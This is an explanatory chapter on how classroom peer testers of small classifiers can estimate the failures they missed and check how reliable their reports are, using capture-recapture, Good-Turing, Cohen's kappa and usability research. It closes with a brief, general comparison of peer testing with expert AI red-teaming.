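After a builder has repaired everything on her worksheet, the model may still have failures that the testers missed. They may not have tried the conditions that cause a failure, or they may have tried them without the failure appearing. Coverage can therefore mean the share of the conditions of use that testers tried, or the share of the model's failures that they found. The builder can count the conditions, but she has to estimate the total number of failures because some may not have been found.

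In these estimates, each kind of failure, such as "misses 'row' from high voices", counts as one failure, however often testers run into it. The counts in the examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Counting the conditions

The plush toy had four classes. Suppose people will use it in three kinds of room (quiet, with people talking, with music playing) and there are four groups of speakers (teenagers with low voices, teenagers with high voices, adults and small children). Adding class as a third axis to the two-axis organiser from the filter workshop gives 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 cells, one for each combination. For the background class, the speaker says something other than a key word. If the log contains tests in 22 cells, the testers have covered 46% of them.

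Which 26 cells are empty matters a lot. Small children account for 12 of the 48. If all 12 are empty, the testers have tried 61% of the cells for everybody else and none for the children the toy was made for. Scattered gaps are less serious, and 16 well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair of conditions at least once. The testers can choose them by drawing a four-by-four square, with the classes down the side and the speakers along the top, and assigning the rooms so that all three appear in every row and every column. They will then test at least once for a failure that depends only on a child's voice and music, but may not test for one that also depends on the word "ball".

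The 46% also gives every cell equal weight. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, weight conditions by how often they occur in use, and split a model's accuracy between well-covered conditions and the rest. If the 22 cells make up 80% of the toy's use, and the toy is right 90% of the time in them, its overall accuracy is between 72% (if it is always wrong in the other cells) and 92% (if it is always right).

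A finer grid makes the same session look worse. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 short recordings of two people's movements into 14 conditions by activity, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of the movement. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell into conditions with fewer than five recordings. They found about the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take this as a sign that the problem is general. It may also just show that any small collection looks thin when divided finely enough. A class should therefore agree on its grid before testing, and shouldn't compare its percentage with one from a class that used a different grid.

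### The discovery formula

Usability researchers, who watch people use software to find out where they get stuck, have a formula for the share of problems found. It is the one given earlier for repeated tests, except that p is now one tester's chance of finding a given failure during her whole turn. If n testers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one of them finds it with probability

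1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each tester has a 30% chance of finding any given failure (p = 0.3), five testers find 83% of the failures. If the chance is 5% (p = 0.05), five testers find 23%, and it would take 32 testers to find 80%.

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this curve to 11 studies in which users tried out an interface or evaluators inspected one. The fitted values of p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with an average of 0.31, so five people would find between 47% and 99% of the problems. Nobody seems to have measured p for peers who test classifiers, so using 0.3 for a class would be a guess.

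In one of the studies, three groups inspected the same telephone banking system. The rate was 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. The fitted total was 12 problems for the untrained group and 16 for either group of specialists. This is only one system, but it suggests that peer testing could underestimate the total number of problems as well as find them more slowly.

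Using an average p can also overestimate the share of failures found when some are much harder to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 failures, and each tester has a 0.55 probability of finding each of ten and a 0.05 probability of finding each of the other ten. The average is 0.3, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 83% of the failures and ten will find 97%. The actual shares are about 60% and 70%, because the first few testers find nearly all the easy failures and later testers mostly find them again. Similar testers also lead to an overestimate, because each new one adds less than the formula predicts.

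The formula became famous through the rule of thumb that five users are enough. *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) used the typical rate of 31%, at which five users find about 84% of the problems. *Why and When Five Test Users Aren't Enough* (Woolrych and Cockton, 2001) objected that this rate was optimistic and that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about individual differences. *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013) describes several tests in which the rule failed. In one, with 49 people and four websites, it took far more than five users to find 85% of the problems. Another study found only 35%.

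For *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. A class with only one set of five testers can't tell whether they found nearly all of the problems or just over half.

The rule is still defensible for its intended purpose. Nielsen recommended running many small tests and fixing problems between them, rather than testing five people once and concluding that no problems remain. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* sensibly interprets the rule to mean that five users find about 85% of the more obvious problems, those that affect more than a third of users, and only a few of the rest.

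### Comparing two groups' lists

The discovery formula needs a value for p, but two groups can estimate the total number of failures without one if they test the same model separately and compare their lists. Suppose the first group finds 12 failures, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second group found six of the first group's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 failures are half of the total, there are 20. Together the groups have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different failures, which leaves about four unseen.

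Biologists call this capture-recapture, because they use it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If the groups find n₁ and n₂ failures and share m, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. This estimate tends to come out too high when the numbers are small, and it fails completely when the groups share nothing. A common correction is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

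which gives 13 × 11/7 − 1, or about 19.4. The correction takes care of an arithmetical bias, and does nothing for the ways in which a real session can go wrong. The table shows some of them for a model with 20 failures, using the simpler formula.

| What happens | First group | Second group | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups work separately and match their lists correctly | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
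| The second group hears of two more of the first group's failures and adds them | 12 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| The groups record two different failures as the same one | 12 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 2 |
| The groups fail to notice that they share one of the six | 12 | 10 | 5 | 24 | 7 |
| A muted microphone gives the second group two false failures | 12 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| The groups divide the rooms between them | 12 | 10 | 3 | 40 | 21 |

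Talk between groups makes the estimate too low, and dividing up the work makes it too high. Vague descriptions can do either. If both lists say "gets confused by noise", one group may mean a false alarm and the other a missed word, and counting these as the same failure lowers the estimate. Gosky's *Bayesian Analysis and Matching Errors in Closed Population Capture Recapture Models* describes the same bias in wildlife surveys that identify animals by their DNA, where close relatives can look like one animal. If the two groups describe one failure in different words, the estimate rises. One matching error changes the estimated number of unseen failures from four to two or seven, so the groups should match their lists by expected class, actual class and conditions rather than by the wording of the comments.

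False failures raise the estimate in a predictable way. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) estimated how many links connect the parts of a huge AI-written proof and checked the estimates against a complete index. When 81.8% of the matches from a text search were correct, the estimate was 1.22 times the true number, which is 1 divided by 0.818. In the muted-microphone row, 10 of the second group's 12 reports are genuine, so the estimate is 1.2 times as high as it should be.

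Unequal difficulty is probably the worst problem for peers. Suppose ten of the 20 failures are so obvious that each group finds them with probability 0.9, and ten are so obscure that each group finds them with probability 0.2. On average, each group finds 11 and they share 8.5, which gives an estimated total of about 14. Together they have found 13 or 14 different failures, so the estimate implies that almost none are left, although six or seven are. Two groups of similar teenagers would also produce an underestimate, because both have a near-zero probability of finding the failures that only small children trigger, and the overlap doesn't reflect those failures.

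Software engineers have tried the method on inspections, in which several people check the same document for defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared estimates with the known number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates were generally too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two peer groups count as only two inspectors, so "about four unseen" is a rough hint at best. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, used documents that students had written in a final-year course. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped to decide whether a document needed another inspection. For a class, deciding whether to test again is a more realistic use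 of the estimate than counting the missing failures.

### Failures seen only once

A class that can't keep two groups apart can use a single log. Suppose five testers log 40 observations, each recording that one tester met one kind of failure. The observations cover 20 kinds, eight of which appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next observation has about a 20% chance (8/40) of being a new kind.

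We can see why by imagining that one of the 40 observations, picked at random, came last. It would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of eight of the 40. The 41st observation should therefore have about an eight in 40 chance of being new, provided that it comes from the same sort of tester doing the same sort of test.

The 20% is the estimated chance that the next failure observed will be of a new kind, not the share of failures still missing or the chance that the next test finds something new. If the 40 observations came from 200 tests, most of which found no failure, the chance per test is 8/200, or 4%, so the class can expect a new kind of failure about once in 25 tests.

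Forty observations give only a rough figure. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the smallest worst-case mean squared error that any method can achieve between 1/(4n) and 0.617/n for n observations. At 40 observations, this corresponds to a typical error of 8 to 12 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 10% or 30%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee that holds 95% of the time, but at 40 observations it allows an error of 83 percentage points either way. Reducing that to ten points would take about 2,600 observations.

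Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method to automated software testing. He treats testing as a survey of species, where each test input is an animal and each kind of program behaviour is a species. An ecologist can infer something about the species she hasn't caught from the number of rare species she has. In one example, he ran a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly varies inputs and feeds them to other software, on a library that reads pictures. In 12 hours it ran 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths through the program that occurred only once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about seven in a million that the next input finds a new path.

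The same counts can give an estimated total. If a log of n observations contains S kinds, f₁ of them seen once and f₂ seen twice, an estimate known as Chao1 is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂).

If six of the class's 20 kinds appear exactly twice, the formula gives 20 + (39/40) × 64/12, or about 25, which leaves five unseen. The estimate can also be wrong with far more data than a class will have. Böhme's counts implied about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

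Borsci and colleagues describe how to correct the discovery formula using the kinds of failure seen only once. In the class's log, each tester met eight of the 20 known kinds on average, which suggests that p = 0.4 and that the class found 92% of all kinds. But the 20 leaves out the unseen kinds, so 0.4 is too high. The correction averages two lower estimates of p. The first divides p by 1 plus the share of kinds seen only once, which gives 0.4/(1 + 8/20) = 0.29. The second subtracts 1/n from p, where n is the number of testers, and multiplies the result by 1 − 1/n, which gives (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.16. The average is about 0.22, and with that value five testers would find only 72% of the kinds. Depending on the method, the same log therefore gives an estimate of 22, 25 or 28 failures in all. The class can fairly report that there are "probably two to eight more, of the sort we were able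 to find".

Peers can easily distort these estimates. If they chase a failure that someone has just found, they see the same kind several times instead of once, and the estimate drops even though nobody has learned anything about the failures that remain. If they avoid repeating each other, too many kinds appear only once and the estimate rises. For this reason, only the planned tests should count. The estimate also depends on how finely testers sort the failures. The estimated chance of finding something new is zero if they sort all 40 observations into six broad kinds, each seen several times, and 100% if they give every input its own kind. If the testers are similar to each other, the estimate is too low for anyone unlike them, because the 20% applies only to the next observation by the same group.

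### Planting faults

A teacher can also measure how good the testers are by planting faults for them to find. This is capture-recapture again, with the planted faults as the marked animals. Suppose she plants ten, and the testers find six of them along with nine natural failures. If they found natural failures at the same 60% rate, there are 9/0.6 = 15 in all, and they missed six.

The method depends on the planted faults being as hard to find as the natural ones, and people tend to plant obvious ones. If testers find 60% of the planted faults but only 30% of 30 natural failures, the method will estimate 15 natural failures instead of 30. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 real defects from each document's own history back into it, which is a good way around this problem. A teacher can likewise keep a list of past students' mistakes, such as a mask worn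 in only one training class or a background class of four clips. These may still be a little too easy to find, since somebody has already found them.

Ten planted faults are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding six of the ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and so with a total of 10 to 34 natural failures.

Planting faults is harder in a classifier than in a document, because bad training data can change how the classifier responds to everything, while a wrong sentence on one page leaves the other pages alone. A planted fault may create new failures or hide natural ones, and ten faults would probably ruin a model with four classes. It's more practical to plant one or two faults in each of several projects and pool the results. The researchers who used deliberately faulty classifiers in interviews could have measured a finding rate in a similar way.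 The teacher should save a clean copy, plant the faults in a duplicate, and check that each one causes a failure, because otherwise the testers will seem to have missed something that wasn't there.

### When to stop and when to bring in other people

A builder who is still changing her model gains little by looking for every failure, because each new version may have new ones. She can stop as soon as she finds a failure worth repairing. Nielsen and Landauer calculated that testing a medium-sized software project gives the most benefit for its cost with about three users, although a project that won't change again justifies about 15. Their figures are for commercial software, but the same reasoning applies to her model.

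When she is testing a version she means to keep, stopping once nobody has found anything new for a while can work badly. In Böhme's example, the fuzzer's last new path was 18 minutes old after 12 hours, yet the Good-Turing estimate was that another would turn up about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the last new path was only 31 seconds old, but the estimated wait had grown to 15 minutes. Someone going by the time since the last discovery would have been wrongly tempted to stop at 12 hours and to continue at 24.

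A better rule uses the whole log. After every 20 planned tests, the class divides the number of failures seen only once by the number of tests so far. The result estimates the chance that the next test will find a new failure, so at 4% the class can expect to find one in about 25 tests. At the 48 seconds per test of a tightly planned lesson, that is 20 minutes of work for one pair. Before the session, the class decides how much work it is willing to do to find one more failure. If the limit is 40 minutes for one pair, or 50 tests, the class stops when the result is 2% or lower.

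Two requirements keep the class from stopping too early. First, the class should run at least 100 tests and try every pair of conditions in its grid, since a log of five successful tests also gives 0%. If new failures turn up in 2% of tests, 100 tests have an 87% chance of showing at least one. Second, the figure should stay at or below 2% for two batches in a row. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, used a similar safeguard on 218 projects in which online workers tested apps. Their program closed a project once the testers had found as many bugs as it predicted and the prediction had stayed the same for two samples in a row. Without the requirement of a steady prediction, the program sometimes did quite badly. With it, the typical project had received all its reported bugs by the closing time and needed about 30% fewer reports.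 The study counts only bugs that were reported before the project actually ended, so it doesn't measure how many the workers never found.

Wang and colleagues' early predictions were also too low, typically by 29% after a tenth of the reports had come in and by 17% after a fifth. An average project received 213 reports, so a class with 40 reports has about a fifth of that number and should treat its own estimate as a minimum.

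Some gaps call for different testers immediately, whatever the figure is. If the cells for small children are empty, for instance, the class has to find a small child. The class should also invite someone new when its figure reaches 2%, because a low figure may mean only that this group has run out of failures it can find. The newcomer should differ from the group in a way that matters for the model, such as age or accent for a speech classifier, and run 20 tests. If people like her find new failures in 10% of their tests, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If she does, the class needs more testers like her and a separate count for them, since, as MeasuringU puts it, "you start over" when the users change.

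## How reliable testers' reports are

The estimates of missed failures depend on the log being accurate, but testers can disagree about the same model. Suppose Aashvi records that the plush toy fails on "row" and Naeem records that it works. The toy may respond differently from one try to the next. The testers may have expected different things because nobody told them whether a tune that starts five seconds late counts as a success. Even if they expected the same thing, the tune may have been so faint that only Naeem heard it. Or one of them may have ticked the wrong box.

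Reliability is the extent to which repeated tests, or different testers, give the same result. Repeating a test helps when the model's answer varies, and a factsheet helps when it is unclear what the model should do. Observable criteria help when testers judge the same answer differently, and a second reader helps when there are mistakes in the notes or sums. Each remedy does little for the other problems. For example, if Aashvi doesn't know whether a late tune counts, repeating the test five times won't settle it.

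### When the model's answer varies

If an input fails 40% of the time and two testers each try it once, they get different results 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), even if neither makes a mistake. If each tester instead tries it five times and reports the majority result, disagreement only falls to 43%, because five tries can easily produce a majority of either result. For an input that fails 10% of the time, the same change cuts disagreement from 18% to under 2%.

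Testers should therefore write down a count, such as "2 of 5", rather than a verdict. If one log has "1 of 5" and the other "3 of 5", the builder can see that her model is inconsistent, whereas "works" and "fails" may lead her to think one of the testers was careless.

Repeating an evaluation doesn't remove all the variation in its scores, even when the evaluator is automated. *LiveEvalBench* (2026) uses an automated evaluator to score web pages that AI models have generated. Repeating the evaluation reduced the average standard deviation of a task's scores by about a quarter, from 23.8 to 17.6.

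### When nobody has specified the right answer

In their workshop on image generators and search tools, Solyst, Peng and colleagues gave teenagers a log sheet that asked whether each input "broke the AI", with the options yes, no and unsure. An input counted as breaking the AI if the teenager thought the output was incorrect, disagreed with it, or thought it could harm people. This definition suits an open search for problems, but it makes the answers hard to count. A search suggestion can be accurate and still hurtful, so two teenagers could reasonably give opposite answers about it. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen similarly found that people who evaluate software for ease of use accept anything as a problem when the criteria are vague.

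For the plush toy, a factsheet could settle most such questions in advance. It might say that the tune should start within two seconds when somebody a metre away says "row" at normal volume, and the toy should ignore similar words such as "grow". If a tester meets a case the factsheet doesn't cover, she can mark it "unsure" and let the builders decide later. The builders may be tempted to rule that every awkward case is outside the toy's purpose, so she should describe the input and ask them what ought to happen before she tells them what the toy did.

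### When testers judge outputs differently

Testers need little judgement to report a classifier's output, which is the name of a class, but more to report what a picture shows. In the second week of the filter workshop, 14 teenagers ran 1,200 tests on the image model behind TikTok's filter tool to see whether it reinforced gender and racial stereotypes when they asked for different occupations. Morales-Navarro and colleagues describe how the teenagers then had to decide whether the people in the pictures had changed.

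Several groups judged pictures by overall impression. Twyla scored each picture from 0 to 100 for masculinity and femininity. Selena objected to judging who looked older, because "what 'older' means is kind of subjective", and Ziyi proposed looking for wrinkles and grey hair instead. For rappers, Ziyi suggested recording facial hair rather than deciding who looked like a man.

Observable criteria like these make it easier for people to agree, but they can measure the wrong thing. Using facial hair to identify men, for example, misses those who are clean-shaven. When the researchers later coded the pictures for age, they also used grey hair and wrinkles, and they counted smile lines as wrinkles. Since a quarter of the prompts asked for "a happy [occupation]", they may have coded some people as older only because they were smiling. Testers can catch such problems by judging ten pictures both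 by impression and by criterion, then looking closely at any where the two judgments differ.

### Teenagers and researchers on the same pictures

The TikTok audit also provides the closest comparison between young testers and experts. The teenagers worked in six small groups and analysed 13 of the 25 occupations. Researchers with auditing experience then coded all 1,200 pictures.

| Occupation | Teenagers' finding | Researchers' finding |
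|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 91.7% men | 94% masculine |
| Rapper | 96% more masculine | 96% masculine |
| Fast-food worker | 80% feminine | 75% feminine |
| Nail technician | 87% more feminine | 75% feminine |
| Priest | 100% men | 83% masculine |

Each occupation had 48 pictures. If the testers and the researchers both counted all of them, their counts differed by one picture for carpenters, six for nail technicians and eight for priests. The pair who analysed priests sorted people only into male and female, whereas the researchers could also answer "ambiguous", which may explain part of that gap. The match on rappers is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the teenager Ibrahim recorded whether people looked more masculine than in the original photograph, while the researchers recorded only whether they looked masculine.

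The teenagers and the researchers always agreed on the direction of the change, but not on its size. The teenagers found that the model made priests male more often than it did carpenters, while the researchers found the reverse. Professional tools have a similar weakness. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten instruments for measuring bias on the same ten AI models. All ten detected bias, but their rankings of the models were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A builder can therefore put more trust in a report that her model fails for high voices than in a report that high voices are a worse problem than background noise.

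Only two groups of teenagers looked at race. Ibrahim reported that every rapper had darker skin than the person in the original photograph. The researchers had no figure to compare with this, because they had stopped coding skin complexion after failing to agree on it. But they found that the model appeared to change the person's race in 60% of the pictures of rappers, compared with 13% of all pictures.

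Age was not part of the hypothesis, but five of the six groups reported on it. Changes in age, counting smile lines, were the most common by the researchers' measure, affecting 47% of the pictures. Morales-Navarro and colleagues knew of no other audit of bias in images that had studied age. It is encouraging that the groups reported a change outside the hypothesis, because *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, warns that giving young people a structure for an audit can narrow the harms they notice.

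The comparison tested whether teenagers could interpret a shared set of pictures much as experts do, and for gender they mostly could. It didn't test whether the teenagers would have found the same failures on their own. A researcher worded the hypothesis from the teenagers' ideas, and the researchers supplied the photographs. The researchers also designed their coding scheme after seeing how the teenagers had analysed the pictures, and used the same three headings of gender, age and race.

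The choice of occupations probably made agreement easier too. Ziyi said her group picked the ones with "the most physical change", and people are more likely to agree about large changes than subtle ones. The results also apply to only one setting of the tool. When Horacio doubled the strength of the prompt, he saw gender changes that had not appeared in the original tests. To compare how well teenagers and experts find failures, researchers would have to give both groups the same model, keep them apart, let them choose their own inputs, and check every reported failure.

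### Correcting for chance

The researchers also disagreed with each other. Three of them discussed 20 pictures together and then separately coded the same 240. In most categories they agreed on 76% to 92% of the pictures, but they agreed on only about 50% for skin complexion and for whether the model had exaggerated a person's gender. Evidently experienced auditors also find it hard to judge whether someone looks "more feminine". When the researchers replaced these two categories with simpler questions, such as whether the person now appeared to be of a different gender, agreement rose to just over 80%.

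A percentage like this can be misleading, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two people who classify the same items. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two testers judge the same 40 outputs. One marks 10 as failures and the other marks 12, including eight that both mark. Two are marked only by the first tester and four only by the second, so both call the remaining 26 correct. They agree on 8 + 26 = 34 of the 40, or 85%.

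To find the chance agreement, imagine that they hand out the same numbers of failures at random. Both would mark an output as a failure with probability 10/40 × 12/40 = 0.075, and both would call it correct with probability 30/40 × 28/40 = 0.525. Together that makes 0.60, so

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, give a common set of labels, under which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. With 40 outputs, the estimate in this example is too imprecise to support a single label, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.90, or from fair to almost perfect.

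In the TikTok audit, the researchers' agreement averaged 0.65 across their final categories, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.72, measured by Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Kappa's correction for chance matters for changes of race, which were rare. The researchers agreed on 82.5% of the pictures, but two people who each marked a random 13% of the pictures would agree on 77%. Since 0.65 is an average, the kappa for race alone may well be lower.

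Kappa works only if both testers have judged the same items. If they choose their own inputs and list only the failures, no one can count the items that both judged correct. For such lists, Lewis and Sauro recommend dividing the number of shared problems by the number of distinct problems found. If lists of 10 and 12 failures share eight, the result is 8/14, or 57%. Neither measure shows whether the testers are right, because two testers who misread the factsheet in the same way can agree perfectly.

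### Mistakes in notes and sums

Ishmael and Ziyi's audit of a classmate's filter contained faulty figures. Their shares of male, female and non-binary people in the input pictures added up to 120%. According to Morales-Navarro and colleagues, the pair also wrote that 26% of the 33 pictures had a changed hairstyle, but eight pictures would be 24% and nine would be 27%.

A reader who has only the percentages can see that something is wrong but can't correct it. The pair had kept a table with each input, its output and their notes, so somebody could recount. Their main finding, that every output looked female, doesn't depend on the faulty shares. The 80% for fast-food workers in the TikTok audit is also puzzling, since no whole number of pictures out of 48 gives it. The entry names only the prompt "fast food worker at work", which had 12 pictures, but 80% isn't possible with 12 either. The group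 may have rounded the figure or left some pictures out.

A second reader can catch mistakes in the notes as well as in the arithmetic. Ziyi, who ran the tests while Ishmael took notes, could have annotated some of the later pictures without looking at Ishmael's notes and then compared the two versions. If four of 40 rows contain a mistake, a random check of eight rows has a 61% chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 20 has a 95% chance. If the classifier runs on live input, the second reader needs a recording of the test.

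In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), expert evaluators did worse as they moved from one task to the next. Their written descriptions also became less detailed, especially when a problem resembled one they had already reported. Teenagers are unlikely to do better by their thirtieth test, so any check of their reports should include some from the end of the session.

### How little evaluators overlap

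Usability researchers use the term "evaluator effect" for differences between people who examine the same product by the same method. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies of the effect and found that the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

Evaluators disagree about usability problems even when they watch the same recordings. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by just one. Each evaluator also chose the ten most severe problems, and no problem appeared on all four lists.

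In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) repeated the exercise with 19 experienced professionals in two groups. On average, each reported about a third of the problems their group found. When several people reported the same problem, they often disagreed about its importance. For at least 24% of these problems, one person called the problem critical and another called it minor.

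Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 results on agreement between usability evaluators and reports a median of 27%. The median was 59% in the studies where evaluators had watched the same people use the product, so much of the disagreement in the other studies may come from differences in what evaluators saw. Peers who test a classifier on the same inputs should probably agree more than usability evaluators do, since a wrong class on the screen is easier to spot than a user's moment of confusion. In a peer audit, however, testers choose their own inputs, which may lower their agreement.

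Two audit reports with little in common may both be correct if, for example, one auditor tried whispering and the other tried a noisy room. A class can check how reliable its testers are by giving two of them the same ten inputs and comparing the results. For the rest of the session, the two can choose their own inputs, which improves coverage.

### Reports of failures that aren't there

Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators, which finds more problems. But Cockton, Woolrych and colleagues say in *Changing Analysts’ Tunes* that adding evaluators can also produce many false reports.

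In Cockton and Woolrych's *Understanding inspection methods*, 99 analysts working in groups predicted which features of a drawing program would cause trouble. The researchers then watched people use the program on tasks designed to bring out every predicted problem. Only 31% of the predictions proved correct. In Cockton, Woolrych and Hindmarch's *Reconditioned Merchandise*, later groups had to explain on a form how they had found each problem and why they had rejected others. The share of correct predictions was 50% in one study and between 48% and 63% in the next. These groups examined a transport website, not the drawing program, so the form may not explain all of the improvement. Problems that analysts had found by merely scanning the site were more often false.

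A peer tester has an advantage over these analysts because she reports what she has seen the model do. When her reports are false, the cause is more likely to be a muted microphone, a misread factsheet or a hasty generalisation, such as "fails for tall people" after one tall person had trouble.

False reports accumulate as more testers join. Suppose a model has 20 real failures, each tester finds each of them with probability 0.3, and each tester also makes two false reports that nobody else makes. One tester would report about six real failures and two false ones. Five testers together would report about 17 real failures and ten false ones, and ten testers would report about 19 real failures and 20 false ones.

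The class could count only failures that at least two testers reported. With five testers, this rule would remove all ten false reports, but also about seven of the 17 real failures. It is especially unsuitable when a failure affects only some people. If just one tester has a high voice, nobody else can confirm that the toy ignores high voices. Asking that tester to repeat the test while somebody else watches makes more sense, and takes less than a minute with a live classifier.

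### What consensus can guarantee

Morales-Navarro and colleagues sorted the 50 failure cases from the plush-toy workshop by suspected cause, but did not measure agreement between coders. Two researchers coded the material together, and a third who knew the data helped settle disagreements. Because the study was small and exploratory, they chose to discuss each case until everyone agreed rather than code separately and compare results.

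This procedure ensures that more than one person considered each case, and discussion can improve judgements. In *Can we evaluate the quality of software engineering experiments?* (2010), four reviewers who worked in two pairs and discussed their assessments were more reliable than eight who didn't discuss them. Discussion can also uncover new problems. In a pilot study in *The Effect of Group Discussions in Usability Inspections*, potential users of a music website listed problems alone and then discussed them in groups. A quarter of the issues from the discussion were new, and the groups dropped or changed most of the individual ones.

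The researchers talked until they agreed on everything, so their consensus doesn't show how often they would have agreed working alone, or whether another team would get the same counts. They attributed 13 cases to a lack of variety in the training data and 13 to a lack of examples, and these causes overlap. If another team moved two cases from one group to the other, the counts would be 15 and 11, and one cause would look more important. Even if everyone agreed on what a tester suspected, the tester could still be wrong.

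Talking can also make people overconfident. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists* (2002), 11 specialists inspected a website alone and then met in four groups to combine their findings. On average, any two specialists shared only 9% of the problems they found, yet the specialists felt they largely agreed. They took their different observations as evidence of the same underlying issues, so the meetings made them more confident in their own inspections.

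People can avoid much of this by following Lewis and Sauro's advice to work independently first, then measure their agreement, and only then discuss the differences. Two members of a class could sort the same 50 failure cases separately, then calculate kappa before discussing their answers. If they keep their original answers alongside the agreed ones, a later reader can see which cases were hard to classify.

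## Peer testing compared with expert red-teaming

Two testers can agree on everything they saw and both miss a failure that takes special knowledge to find. Companies that release AI systems look for such failures with red teams, whose members try to make the system misbehave. Most research on red-teaming concerns large generative models, such as chatbots and image generators, so the comparison with peers who test small classifiers is indirect. A chatbot can write almost anything, whereas the plush toy has four possible answers. Findings about how to choose and instruct testers probably apply to both, but the failures often differ.

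### How an expert red team works

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), expert red-teaming typically takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. The team first agrees on a scope. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists questions for this stage, including what the team is testing, what threat it is imitating, which weakness it is looking for and what would count as success. For the plush toy, a red team might decide to test the whole product rather than just the classifier. Its list of threats could include a stranger getting hold of recordings from a child's bedroom and the toy playing a tune at three in the morning. A classmate testing whether "row" works would probably not think of either threat.

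The team also has to arrange access. Some red teams see only what a customer sees, while others can examine the model's inner workings. Once testing starts, a skilled tester changes direction whenever an answer looks promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts the ability to design inputs for a particular system as a key advantage of red-teaming over standard test questions.

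After testing, someone has to decide which findings matter most, a step called triage. The result depends heavily on who does it. When Park and colleagues showed four practitioners the same findings about a shopping chatbot, one ranked failures by severity first and then frequency, another started with the most frequent kind, and a third would report any privacy or fairness failure, however rare. The report to the developers should therefore include the original inputs and answers, so that readers with other priorities can rank the findings again.

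Testers described as expert red-teamers may have little experience. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to the red-teaming of generative AI for *Organization Matters*. More than half had done this work for less than a year, and one team consisted of four part-time interns. They did have an assignment, paid time and often a list of harms to look for, which peer testers usually lack.

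*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. The table compares typical red-teaming with peer testing.

| | Peer testing of a small classifier | Expert red-teaming of a large generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find out whether the model works for other people | Find harmful behaviour, weaknesses and ways to misuse the system |
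| Knowledge | What it is like to build and use such a model | Security, the system's design, or a subject such as medicine |
| Access | The running model, and often the builder and her training data | Anything from the public version to the model's inner workings |
| Cost | A few minutes to several hours of class time | Thirty minutes to two weeks of specialists' time |
| Failures reached | Those that depend on the voices, bodies, rooms and habits in the group | Those that take skill, inside access or specialist knowledge to find |
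| Record kept | A worksheet, ideally including tests that went as expected | A report on weaknesses, which the company may keep private |

According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), organisations with fewer resources may be unable to use outside red-teamers at scale. A class doesn't need to hire testers because the students can test one another's models.

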